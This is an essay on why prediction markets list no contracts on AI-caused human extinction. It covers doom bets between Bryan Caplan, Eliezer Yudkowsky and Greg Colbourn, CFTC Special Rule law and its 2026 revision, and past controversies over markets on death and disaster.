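| Chance of extinction within ten years | Break-even repayment on $100 | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150 | 4.1% |
| 20% | $185 | 6.3% |
| 50% | $296 | 11.5% |
| 90% | $1,480 | 30.9% |

A believer who puts the chance of extinction at 50% expects to gain from any repayment below $296, and a sceptic who puts it at 1% expects to gain from any repayment above about $150. If they settle on $200, both expect to profit from taking opposite sides, which is unusual for a bet on extinction.

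### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The best-known bet of this kind dates from January 2017. Bryan Caplan, a sceptic and an economist with a perfect record in public bets, bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people to argue that AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal straight away, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that did not share human aims ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan (2017) published the full terms.

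Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet has detailed terms. The world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, and theories that we live in a simulation don't count. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet, though Yudkowsky's need pay only if they inherit more than $200 from him. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. He remarked that he would happily have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

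The bet is much weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. In a comment under the post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. So he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, half-jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's luck and his own lack of it. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about the odds.

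The terms don't imply a single probability of extinction either, because the break-even probability depends on the interest rate. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet. By the formula, Yudkowsky would break even at a 35% chance of extinction if the alternative was to borrow at 2% above inflation, and at almost no chance if it was to borrow at 5.5% above inflation.

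Scott Sumner, another economist, raised a serious objection to the whole scheme in a comment under the post. He asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. If a bank will lend the believer $100 for ten years at 4%, the believer owes it $148 and has no reason to promise a sceptic $200, let alone $296. The sceptic can earn $148 elsewhere and will accept anything better. With enough lenders competing, the bet's implied interest rate would settle close to the ordinary rate, however worried the believers were. Whether ordinary interest rates themselves reflect fear of extinction is a separate matter.

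In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, and announced it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). This bet is shorter, so interest affects its terms less. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, a return of about 19% a year or more. Over four years, the same interest rates of 2% and 5.5% give break-even chances of about 46% and 38%. Colbourn's bet is therefore better evidence of real alarm than Yudkowsky's, though $250 is a small sum that someone might pay just to make a point in public.

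Caplan added that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they should if they take their own view seriously. The table suggests that this criticism is fair only for the most pessimistic. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% should be willing to pay 6.3% interest where other people would pay 4%. This justifies taking a slightly more expensive loan, which by their own estimate they would have an 80% chance of having to repay.

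### Why an exchange can't offer the reversed bet

Two people can make this bet because the skeptic trusts the believer. Jones writes that the believer's obstacle "isn't the apocalypse, it's your own trustworthiness". Exchanges are built so that traders don't have to trust each other, but their usual method doesn't work for this bet.

If Kalshi offered Caplan's original terms, leaving out inflation, it would ask the believer to deposit $200 to guarantee the $200 repayment. The believer would receive $100 from the sceptic, but would still have $100 less to spend before the end of the world than without the bet. Interest on the deposit would hardly make up for that. One of Jones's readers pointed out that a person with that much money could skip the bet and spend the money.

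Another reader pointed out that a house would work better as collateral, because its owner can live in it while spending the loan, as with a mortgage. But to accept houses, an exchange would have to value them, register its claims and evict people who didn't pay, as banks already do, all for one unusual contract.

The alternative is to pay the $100 without security and hope to be repaid. *Betting on bad futures*, a blog post, presents Jones's idea using Alice, who expects the world to end, and Bob, who doesn't. A commenter objected that Alice will have spent everything by the date she predicted. Bob knows this, so he won't lend to her. Someone replied that Alice could still work to pay off the debt. However, she could also declare bankruptcy.

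An exchange would have this problem with thousands of traders at once. The people most eager to take the advance would be those least likely to save for the repayment, and every repayment would fall due on the same day. If 10,000 believers had each taken $100 and promised $200, the exchange would owe the sceptics $2 million that day. If four in ten believers couldn't pay, it would be $800,000 short. Traders also could not easily resell their positions, because a promise from a careful saver is worth more than one from somebody who has already spent the advance. Yes shares on Kalshi are interchangeable because a full dollar backs each pair of shares.

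An ordinary extinction contract would cause the exchange none of these difficulties. If Kalshi still had staff at the deadline, they would settle the contract as No, pay the No holders and keep the fees. Disputes like Polymarket's over Zelenskyy's suit would be hard to start, since anyone alive to file a challenge would prove that the answer was No. The fact that nobody could collect on Yes shares is a good reason for careful traders to avoid them and for everyone else to ignore the price. It is a much weaker reason for an exchange not to list the contract, because the exchange would only ever have to pay No holders, and it would have held the collateral from the start.

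## The view that US law forbids it

Exchanges might not list extinction contracts because doing so is illegal, even if they would never have to pay Yes holders. People who offer this explanation usually mean the Special Rule of the Commodity Exchange Act. Neither the Special Rule nor the regulation that implements it mentions AI or human extinction, so the legal case depends on showing that extinction falls under one of the subjects they do mention.

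### The Special Rule and regulation 40.11

Congress passed the Special Rule in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. Under it, the CFTC "may determine" that event contracts are contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC can also add "other similar activity" to the list by making a rule. Registered exchanges may not list a contract that the CFTC has found contrary to the public interest.

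The section shows signs of haste. According to the CFTC, it first appeared in the bill at the end of April 2010, less than three months before the Act became law, and it refers to a part of the Commodity Exchange Act that doesn't exist. The only recorded discussion of it is a short Senate exchange between Dianne Feinstein and Blanche Lincoln, the section's author. Lincoln said it was meant to prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events", and to prevent gambling through futures.

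Lincoln's remark is the best evidence that Congress wanted to stop contracts on extinction, since no event would be more devastating. But the phrase "devastating events" is not in the statute, and courts give little weight to what individual senators say in debate. Lincoln was more specific in an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, where she gave "direct references to specific acts of terrorism, named-individual assassinations, military operations" as examples of contracts to prohibit. She thought contracts that help people manage real economic risks should stay legal.

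Congress has banned some subjects by name, but extinction is not one of them. The Act's definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and box-office receipts. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the opening weekend of a film called *Takers*. A month later Congress removed box-office receipts from the definition, so the contracts never traded.

The CFTC implemented the Special Rule in 2011 with regulation 40.11, which is much stricter than the statute. Under the regulation, an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. This seems to remove the choice that the statute gave the CFTC. The regulation also adds two very broad verbs, "relates to" and "references", and defines none of the five activities.

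Lawyers have argued ever since about whether this is a flat ban. A court filing against Kalshi, reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*, contended that the CFTC made the determination Congress asked for when it adopted the regulation, so it need not examine each contract. A document from a Nevada federal case, reprinted in the same book, describes a "general prohibition on the front end", with a later review for contracts that an exchange lists anyway. The CFTC rejects the idea of an automatic ban, pointing out that the regulation provides a 90-day review for contracts that "may" involve a listed activity, which would make little sense if they were all illegal already. It has used the Special Rule to bar contracts only twice, in 2012 and 2023, both times for election contracts and with a specific finding about the public interest.

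Read literally, the 2011 regulation would forbid an extinction contract that mentions war only to exclude it. If Kalshi tried to avoid the list of prohibited subjects by stating that its contract would not pay if a war between countries killed everyone, the contract would then "reference" war.

### The election case

Nadex, which wanted to list contracts on the 2012 elections, was the first exchange to lose under the Special Rule. The CFTC reasoned that buying one meant staking money on a contest between other people, which was gaming. In June 2023 Kalshi self-certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress, and in September the CFTC barred them. It again said that trading the contracts was gaming, and added that many states prohibit betting on elections.

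If the CFTC had been right, an extinction contract would have been at serious legal risk. Its 2023 order defined gambling to include staking something of value on a "contingent event", and human extinction is certainly a contingent event. The CFTC now concedes that this reasoning could have covered every event contract, including one on rain in Chicago. But while the order stood, a lawyer at Kalshi would have had a good argument for advising against an extinction contract.

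Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington threw out the order, ruling that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The court read "involve" as referring to the event that people trade on, and holding an election is neither gaming nor unlawful, even if a state bans betting on it. Because this was enough to decide the case, the court did not consider whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in May 2025.

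While that case was going on, the CFTC was trying to tighten the regulation. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, describes its May 2024 proposal as a categorical ban, under which any contract involving an enumerated activity would automatically be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC withdrew that proposal in February 2026, under a new chairman, Michael Selig. It asked for public comments in March, received about 3,500, and published a very different proposal in June.

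The CFTC approved the final version on 4 December 2026, as release 9334-26. The new rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the 2011 wording will remain in force until February 2027 at the earliest. Gayed and EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) both report that the final rule defines "involve" as the June proposal did, and EconoTimes reports the same timetable for reviews. The CFTC seems not to have substantially changed the proposal on these points.

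### Oil through the Strait of Hormuz

Under the new approach, the CFTC can bar a contract only if it shows that the contract depends on an event rather than the price of a share or a currency, involves an enumerated activity, and is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC cannot presume the last of these from the contract's subject alone.

Most disputes will probably be about whether a contract involves an enumerated activity. Under the new definition, it does only if something that happens within the activity decides how the contract settles. The CFTC illustrates this with two contracts on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict there involves war, because an act of war settles it. A contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not involve war, even though a war could stop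 the flow, because it settles on a measurement of commercial shipping.

Traders in the two contracts would watch the same news, and both prices might jump on the same morning, but the CFTC could review only the first contract. This distinction gives exchanges a definite standard to apply and protects a shipping company that wants to insure against a blocked strait, though it can look artificial.

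The same reasoning applies to crime and terrorism. A contract on whether somebody will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict Bernard Madoff of fraud does not, because a conviction is lawful. Similarly, a contract on whether the Islamic State will attack Baghdad involves terrorism, but a contract on whether a government will tighten airport screening does not, even if the government is responding to such an attack.

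After narrowing the word "involve", the CFTC proposed to read most of the activities themselves broadly. War includes belligerent military activity and violence by organised groups, with or without a formal declaration. Terrorism covers violent or destructive activity outside the United States that has an element of coercion or intimidation and some connection with political or social groups or ideologies. An act can qualify as terrorism even if the perpetrator and motive are unknown, and cyberattacks can count. Assassination covers any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States. The CFTC limits the definitions of terrorism and assassination to events abroad because the same acts at home already count as unlawful activity.

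Gaming is the exception, and the CFTC now defines it narrowly. A game is an activity people take part in for recreation or to entertain others, with rules and a measurable result that depends on luck, skill or athletic ability. Under this definition, the argument that would have classed an extinction contract as gaming in 2023 no longer works.

### Ninety days

The CFTC must start its review within 10 days of a contract's listing. It must send the exchange its concerns in writing by day 15, and the exchange can reply by day 30, offering changes or safeguards. The CFTC's director of market oversight may recommend a decision by day 60, the exchange may answer by day 70, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. The review can run longer only if the exchange requests or agrees to an extension. EconoTimes reports that the contract may stay listed if the review ends without an order.

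Trading can continue while the commissioners decide. The CFTC can ask the exchange to suspend the contract, but it admits that no statute requires the exchange to agree. If the commissioners bar the contract, traders' positions are closed out.

This timetable suits exchanges that list short contracts. A contract on whether one country will bomb another by Friday could open, settle and pay before the CFTC had sent its first letter. To counter this, the CFTC may review similar contracts as a group and bar them all in one order, which would at least stop the exchange from reopening the same contract every week. An extinction contract with a 2040 deadline couldn't avoid review this way, because it would still have more than 13 years left after the CFTC's 90-day review.

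To block an extinction contract, the CFTC's commissioners would have to issue an order with written findings that weigh the relevant factors and explain any departure from earlier decisions. If they are too busy, divided or uninterested to do so, the contract can trade. An exchange that didn't want to risk an order could ask the CFTC to approve the contract before listing it, which would produce a definite answer, or show the staff a draft for an informal opinion.

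### Whether extinction is on the list

The CFTC has never ruled on an extinction contract under the Special Rule, so what follows is an inference from the rule's wording and examples. An extinction contract easily meets the requirement that it depend on an event. The statute also requires that the event have a "financial, commercial, or economic consequence" and be beyond the control of the parties to the contract. Extinction would end all commerce, and hardly any trader could cause it.

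Death by itself is not an enumerated activity. Exchanges already list contracts on natural disasters, which kill people but involve no unlawful act. A contract on whether the human population will fall to zero by 2040, whatever the cause, looks much like the one on oil in the Strait of Hormuz. War could reduce the population, but the contract would settle only on the population count. The problem arises if the contract requires AI to be the cause, because someone must then ask how the people died.

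War and terrorism seem to be the easier categories for such a market to avoid. An AI system that released a lethal virus because people stood in the way of some goal would not obviously be engaging in "military activities". Nor would it be coercing or intimidating anyone, since no one would be left to comply. The CFTC's phrase about violence by organised groups presumably means groups of people, though a lawyer might argue that it covers thousands of AI agents working together. The argument for calling it a war would be stronger if the AI took over an army's drones and missiles.

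An AI that deliberately killed everyone would meet the CFTC's proposed definition of assassination, because it would have intentionally killed some eight billion individuals, nearly all of them outside the United States, and the definition requires nothing more. However, the reasoning behind the definition doesn't fit an extinction contract. The CFTC starts from the dictionary meaning, the murder of a prominent person for a political or social motive. It then drops the need to prove prominence, because anyone who is the subject of an event contract should count as prominent. That makes sense for a contract on a named president, but not for an extinction contract, which names nobody.

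Unlawful activity is the hardest to rule out. Murder is illegal everywhere, and the CFTC uses it as its plainest example. But criminal law is written for people and companies, so an AI that killed on its own initiative would arguably have committed no crime. The company that built it might have committed one, such as criminal negligence. By the logic of the Madoff example, the company's crime shouldn't matter, because the contract would settle on the deaths and not on the company's conduct. Someone at the CFTC could reply that the deaths are part of the company's offence, as a victim's death is part of manslaughter. Nothing in the June proposal decides between these arguments.

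Where states disagree about whether an activity is legal, the CFTC says it will be more likely to treat the activity as unlawful if the contract looks bad for the public. A commission that disliked extinction contracts could take the same approach where criminal law is unclear, though it would have to defend its decision in court.

Whether US law forbids such a contract would depend much on how it was drafted. If a person used an obedient AI to kill everyone, that would be murder and quite possibly terrorism, so a contract that paid in that case would be partly a contract on a crime. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky excludes this case with a clause on AI that someone deliberately uses to end the world. An exchange could copy the clause, though the two men weren't thinking about the Commodity Exchange Act. Kalshi did something similar when it put an exception for death into its contract on Khamenei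 leaving office.

With such a clause, an extinction contract probably falls outside the five enumerated activities, though no one can be certain. The CFTC doesn't need certainty to open a review. Under the June proposal, it needs only a basis to believe that a contract involves one of those activities and may be contrary to the public interest.

### Whether the CFTC would call it harmful

If the CFTC decided that extinction by AI was unlawful activity or a kind of war, it would then have to weigh the public interest. According to EconoTimes, the factors it would consider include the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, the risks of settlement problems, manipulation and misuse of confidential information, and the strain on the exchange's compliance staff.

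In its June proposal, the CFTC said contracts on terrorism, assassination or war were "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. In the final rule, the CFTC expects to reach that finding in the "overwhelming majority of cases" where a contract settles directly on one of the three. So if extinction by AI counted as war, the CFTC would almost certainly rule against an exchange that listed a contract on it.

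If an extinction contract counted only as unlawful activity, the factors would matter more, and the contract does badly on usefulness. A hedge has to pay when things go wrong, but a Yes share on extinction would pay when money had no use. The objection that nobody could collect therefore weakens the legal case for the contract as well as the commercial one. The public would also learn little about the risk from its price, for the same reasons that careful traders avoid it.

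The contract does better on the dangers. The worst fear about contracts on death is that somebody will cause the death to win the bet, but nobody would cause human extinction to collect on a Yes share. Disputes over settlement are also unlikely, because anyone alive to argue would know that extinction had not happened. The two remaining risks come from resale. A trader could buy Yes shares cheaply, spread a false report about a dangerous AI model and sell to the people it frightened. An employee at an AI company who knew of a real danger could buy shares before the public heard about it and sell them afterward.

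The commission could say that the contract offered the public no benefit to weigh against those risks if it wanted to bar the contract, or let the 90-day review period expire if it didn't care.

### The argument for a flat ban

Many people think the CFTC should not weigh such things at all. In April 2026 eight senators, including Jeff Merkley of Oregon, told it to use its existing powers to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military actions, terrorism and sports. The Pechanga Band of Indians, a California tribe, argued that the Act already bars contracts on the enumerated activities and that the CFTC should leave the 2011 regulation unchanged. In July the advocacy group Public Citizen warned of officials who know in advance what a government will do, and of people who might change events to make money (Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*).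 It wanted the CFTC to treat contracts on elections and geopolitical events like those on war.

These critics have a strong case on war contracts. Someone who helps to plan an air strike can bet on it, and a contract that lasts a week can expire long before a 90-day review ends. If the CFTC expects to bar nearly all such contracts, the public seems to gain little from letting people trade them during the review.

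The industry's best argument is that the statute says the CFTC "may" prohibit these contracts. Susquehanna International Group, a large trading firm, asked the CFTC to replace "shall not" in its rule with a power to prohibit particular contracts, and the Coalition for Prediction Markets said that a blanket ban went beyond what Congress had authorised. A ban on everything that "relates to" war would also cover the contract on oil shipments, which has legitimate uses. The CFTC has sided with the industry, and the text of the statute supports that position.

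Neither side's argument applies well to extinction. An official with inside knowledge of a coming extinction could not benefit from it for long, and businesses could not use the contract as insurance. Even the senators' list, which is the broadest, would not clearly cover an AI killing everyone without being ordered to.

### Other ways to stop the contract

If extinction is not on the list, the CFTC could add it. The Special Rule lets it add activities similar to the five, and an AI that sets out to kill people seems similar enough to war or terrorism. An AI that killed everyone by accident would be harder to include. As of June 2026 the CFTC had never added an activity. Doing so takes a formal rule, and the latest one took almost six months from proposal to approval, even after an earlier round of comments. An exchange can list a contract with one day's notice, so it could probably do so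 months before the CFTC finished a rule.

An extinction contract might also conflict with an exchange's ordinary duties. When Kalshi self-certifies a contract, it states that the contract meets all the Act's requirements, including that it is not easy to manipulate and that Kalshi will enforce its terms. With an extinction contract, Kalshi would be promising Yes holders a dollar in circumstances where it could not possibly pay them. A hostile regulator might call that a false certification, which would give it grounds to suspend the listing. Kalshi could answer that the money would be on deposit from the first day and that no customer would ever be able to complain of nonpayment.

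This kind of enforcement does happen. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of some proposed contracts. Kalshi said the filings in question were about the weather. An exchange might well expect filings for contracts on AI-caused extinction to get closer attention than these did.

State law is a further complication. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event that one can't control. That definition covers an extinction contract, but it also covers contracts on the weather or on which company will have the best AI model. The CFTC maintains that federal law overrides such statutes on registered exchanges, and it cites a 2026 decision by a federal appeals court in Kalshi's favour. Many state gaming authorities disagree, and the Congressional Research Service described the litigation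 as ongoing. A victory for the states could hurt Kalshi's whole business, which is mostly sport, but the dispute can't explain why Kalshi offers thousands of other contracts in the meantime and not one on extinction.

The law therefore explains why Kalshi listed no extinction contract in the past better than it explains why Kalshi lists none now. Before September 2024, the regulator treated betting on an event as gaming, under a regulation worded "shall not list". From early 2027, the definition will be narrower, the regulator will have to prove harm, and the deadline will favour the exchange. These rules fall some way short of a prohibition, but Kalshi still has reason for caution, because it could lose after spending money on lawyers for a contract that might bring in very little in fees.

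### Polymarket outside the United States

All of this applies only to registered exchanges. The Special Rule prohibits trading a barred contract "on or through a registered entity", which covers Kalshi and Polymarket US. Polymarket's international platform is not registered, so a CFTC ban on extinction contracts would not directly affect what it lists.

Polymarket's January 2022 settlement with the CFTC was about registration. The company had sold event contracts to Americans without a licence, and it had to wind down the markets that broke the law. The subject of the contracts did not matter. Selling an American a contract on the international platform would be illegal whether it concerned extinction or the Oscars.

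The Commodity Exchange Act's provisions on swaps, which cover many event contracts, generally apply to activity abroad only if it has a direct and significant connection with US commerce or serves to evade the rules. Polymarket is exposed because some Americans disguise their location to use it. If enough of them did, the CFTC could argue that the platform was serving the US market. But that would threaten every contract on the platform, and Polymarket has evidently accepted the risk.

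The CFTC has more practical leverage over the company through its American business, since Polymarket US and the planned brokerage both need the agency's permission to operate. Executives may not want to annoy the agency with a contract on human extinction, even one that is legal where they list it. But they have kept contracts on the war in Ukraine on the international platform, and even paid people a reward for holding some of them, although the CFTC's list names war and doesn't name extinction.

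## The view that exchanges fear a scandal

US law barely applies to Polymarket's international platform, but its staff could still have decided that a bet on everyone's death would look terrible. Kalshi's staff could have decided the same, while also worrying about the law. A company that offered bets on human extinction could easily draw hostile headlines and criticism from senators.

This explanation is an inference from what happened to other contracts on death and disaster. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, and Polymarket's, Shayne Coplan, publicly defended their companies' policies in March 2026, but they were talking about the war with Iran, not AI.

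### The Policy Analysis Market

The most famous scandal over a prediction market happened before either company was founded. In May 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, asked for proposals to test whether markets could forecast events that mattered to the government. Net Exchange, a firm in San Diego, developed the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) with DARPA funding and help from Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed refuge tickets.

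PAM would have let people trade, for real money, on the politics of Middle Eastern countries and the welfare of the United States, with extra contracts on current events. Traders could also have combined several events in one contract to bet on how one would affect another. In a column quoted in Postrel's *A Good Idea, Killed by Bad P.R.*, the economist Hal Varian thought the most useful part would probably have been an index of political instability, a weighted average of political indicators. Registration was to open on 1 August 2003 and trading on 1 October, and DARPA hoped for 10,000 traders by January.

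That Monday, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, held a press conference. They had found PAM's website, where sample screens showed contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. Wyden called the idea of "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" ridiculous and grotesque, according to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003).

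The senators complained first about the cost. DARPA had spent $600,000 on PAM, and the president wanted $8 million over two years for the larger programme it belonged to. The website promised traders that DARPA would not see their names or funds, so Wyden asked why terrorists wouldn't trade to mislead the authorities or raise money for al-Qaeda. He added that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. Dorgan wondered how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel to learn that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow.

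Wyden knew that DARPA had research on how well markets predict things. He called the evidence "pretty sketchy at best" and said that an academic discussion would miss the point, which was that betting on terrorism is morally wrong.

In a Senate speech the same day, *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), Dorgan said he first thought the site must be a spoof from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. On Tuesday the story was on the front page of the New York Times. Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, said in his speech *Trading in Death* (2003) that he too had suspected a hoax, and he demanded a public apology, especially to the families of the September 11 victims. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told a hearing "I share your shock at this kind of program", but he also praised the office behind it as "brilliantly imaginative", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon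 dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

The Pentagon cancelled PAM that day. DARPA had been working on the project for two years, and the cancellation came about a day after the press conference, before the market opened to traders. By the end of the week John Poindexter, who ran the office, had offered to resign.

### Hanson's defence

Hanson has defended PAM ever since. In 2007 he published a history of it, *The Policy Analysis Market*, whose subtitle calls it a "thwarted experiment". By his account, a colleague had included the notorious examples to add interest, and they took up less than 2% of two faint sample screens behind the website's text. Varian likewise wrote that nobody had planned to list assassination contracts, and that the website only mentioned the possibility that traders might propose some.

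So the senators misdescribed the project, but they had not made anything up. The examples were on an official website, and traders could have proposed more like them. The website also told prospective traders that taking part "should prove engaging and may prove profitable", which was unfortunate wording to use near a picture showing a market price for Arafat's assassination.

Hanson answered Wyden's question about terrorists by saying that those who traded to make money would be giving up information, and that "we're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do", as Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones* (2003) quotes him. A terrorist who traded to mislead would have to buy contracts on attacks that never came, and would lose the money. This argument works reasonably well for an intelligence agency that watches the prices and can stop an attack. It is weaker for a commercial exchange, which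 would pay the terrorist without being able to prevent anything. A terrorist who kept the bet small also might not move the price enough for anyone to notice.

In 2005 Hanson went further and argued for the kind of market that the senators thought they had found. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter 2005), a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, calls this a defence of the straw man. Hanson made the modest claim that markets might have some value in predicting specific features of terrorist attacks, but would be much more useful for estimating, for example, how a change in the homeland security budget would affect the harm from terrorism.

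He also studied 396 press items about PAM and found that better-informed coverage was more favourable. A blogger at Econlib (2005) had a similar impression, recalling that the daily papers scorned the idea while slower publications viewed it more favourably. But the favourable articles came too late to help. When Net Exchange announced in November 2003 that it would revive the market privately, it promised to leave out all contracts on violent events.

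An executive could reasonably conclude from this that a few words in the background of a web page can end a project before anyone hears the case for it. But DARPA was unusually vulnerable to political pressure because Congress funds it, and Wyden and Dorgan had threatened to cut off that money. Intrade, a private exchange, later took bets on the capture of Osama bin Laden and the bombing of Iran.

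### Khamenei and Kalshi's death clause

Kalshi got into this kind of trouble even though it had prepared for it. Its contract on Ali Khamenei included an exception for death from the start. If a trader had bought 100 Yes shares at 20 cents and the last price before air strikes killed Khamenei was 40 cents, the trader would get $40, not $100.

Mansour explained the clause on the day of the strikes. "We don't list markets directly tied to death," he wrote, adding that where death is a possible outcome, Kalshi designs the rules so that people can't profit from it. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that the clause was also in Kalshi's CFTC filing when it listed the contract.

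Many traders had evidently not read it, and Kalshi did not help them. As reports of Khamenei's death came in, the company posted on X that the odds of his removal had surged to 68%, and Mansour reposted it, according to InGame. The post mentioned how a death would affect settlement, but Kalshi then had to clarify ambiguous wording. A well-known trader who goes by Domer told Mansour that Kalshi should have paused trading sooner and cancelled every trade made after the first strike.

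Kalshi eventually used an earlier price to pay people who already held shares by then, and refunded those who had bought later. Reports differ on whether that price was the last one before the strikes, the death or the news of the death. After Kalshi refunded fees and net losses, Mansour wrote, "No trader lost money on this market." Some traders posted receipts that seemed to show losses, and a Kalshi employee replied that the reimbursements had gone out as separate credits.

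InGame, citing Mansour, reports that the affair cost Kalshi $2.2 million. The Washington Post, quoted in OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death*, attributes about the same figure to an unnamed person familiar with the discussions. Most reports put the trading at $54 million, though Breen gives $21.7 million, perhaps because Kalshi had contracts with several deadlines.

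Traders sued within days. *Risch v. KalshiEX*, a proposed class action filed in California on 5 March, alleges that Kalshi used what the plaintiffs call a "death carveout" to avoid paying, according to ClassAction.org's *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with 'Death Carveout'* (2026). A second complaint, *Golan v. Kalshi* (2026), proposes a class of everyone in the United States whose Yes or No shares on Khamenei were affected by the clause. It also alleges, but only "upon information and belief", that a Kalshi affiliate was trading in the market.

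Kalshi kept the clause and extended it. On 2 March it filed a rulebook amendment that applies whenever "a natural person who is the primary subject" of a contract dies before the contract expires. The exchange can settle the contract at the last price before the death, and can halt trading if it reasonably believes that the person has died or is about to die.

This rule would not cover an extinction contract, which has no primary subject, but Mansour's general statement that Kalshi doesn't list markets directly tied to death would, because the contract pays only if everyone dies. Kalshi couldn't make the contract acceptable by adding a death clause, because the clause would cancel the only outcome in which Yes pays. For Kalshi, the explanation is therefore based on a stated policy as well as on guesses about what executives fear.

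The policy could still reflect legal limits rather than concern for reputation. Mansour has also said that "regulated prediction markets are not allowed to do war markets", and assassination is one of the activities in the Special Rule. But Gemini, another exchange under the CFTC, offered a contract on whether Khamenei would remain Supreme Leader. When he died, Gemini settled the contract as No, and those who had bet against him collected in full. PredictIt, a smaller site that operates under a special letter from the CFTC, had a contract on him vacating the office and paid Yes. Kalshi was stricter than these two American competitors, which suggests that it was protecting its reputation as well as obeying the law.

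Polymarket's international platform had no death clause in its Khamenei contract. Its users argued instead about whether enough credible outlets had confirmed the death before midnight on 28 February. One trader made more than $553,000, according to Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation*.

The same difference matters for contracts on Donald Trump leaving office early, which both exchanges have offered. If Trump died as president, Kalshi would settle its contract at the last price under its rulebook. Under Polymarket's standard wording, a contract pays Yes holders if a leader "ceases to be" in office, and death counts. If its Trump contract uses that wording, Yes holders would collect a full dollar even if he were murdered. In late February, six Democratic senators led by Adam Schiff urged the CFTC to prohibit contracts tied to an individual's death, citing examples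 from Polymarket about the fates of political figures.

### The nuclear contract

Polymarket does have limits, but it seems to discover them by listing markets that cross them. In early March 2026 it was running a contract called "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?", with deadlines at the end of March, the end of June and the end of the year. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Futurism, people traded $10,000 on it on the Friday before the strikes on Iran and almost $244,000 the following Tuesday, bringing the total above $830,000. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* put the total at close to a million dollars, and The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) found at least $650,000 in a cached copy of the page.

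That Tuesday, Polymarket advertised the contract on X as showing a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. The post drew an immediate backlash. The political writer David Sirota accused the company of creating a market that would "monetize a nuclear attack" at a time when government insiders seemed to be betting on military decisions. Polymarket deleted the post, and by Wednesday morning it had replaced the contract's page with a notice saying the event "has been archived". 404 Media thought this odd because Polymarket leaves many old bets on display.

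Polymarket did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment for *Polymarket Decides Incentivizing a Nuclear Detonation Might Be a Bad Idea*, and The Block's article includes no reply from the company either. Its reasons for removing the contract are therefore not confirmed, but the timing makes them fairly easy to infer. 404 Media reported that the contract was up for only a few hours, while Futurism says Polymarket had listed it the previous November, which fits the trading figures better. Similar contracts went back to at least 2023. CoinDesk's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry* reports nearly $700,000 in trades on the 2023 version and more than $1.7 million on one that expired in 2025. Both stayed up until they expired and settled as No.

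Polymarket allowed nuclear contracts for about three years and removed one after a war and Polymarket's own advertisement had drawn attention to it. So it didn't object to the subject or the amount of money. The contracts also show that many traders will bet on something close to the apocalypse, although a single detonation would leave most of them alive to collect their winnings.

A month later, on 3 April, Iranian forces shot down two American military aircraft, and Polymarket opened a contract on the day that the pilots would be rescued while one of the crew was still missing. Seth Moulton, a congressman and Marine Corps veteran, wrote that the missing person could be "your neighbor, a friend, a family member" and that people were betting on whether they would be saved. This time Polymarket explained itself, saying that the contract did not meet its integrity standards and "should not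 have been posted" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

### Profiting from death

People object to contracts on death and disaster for different reasons, and most of these reasons lose force when the contract is on extinction.

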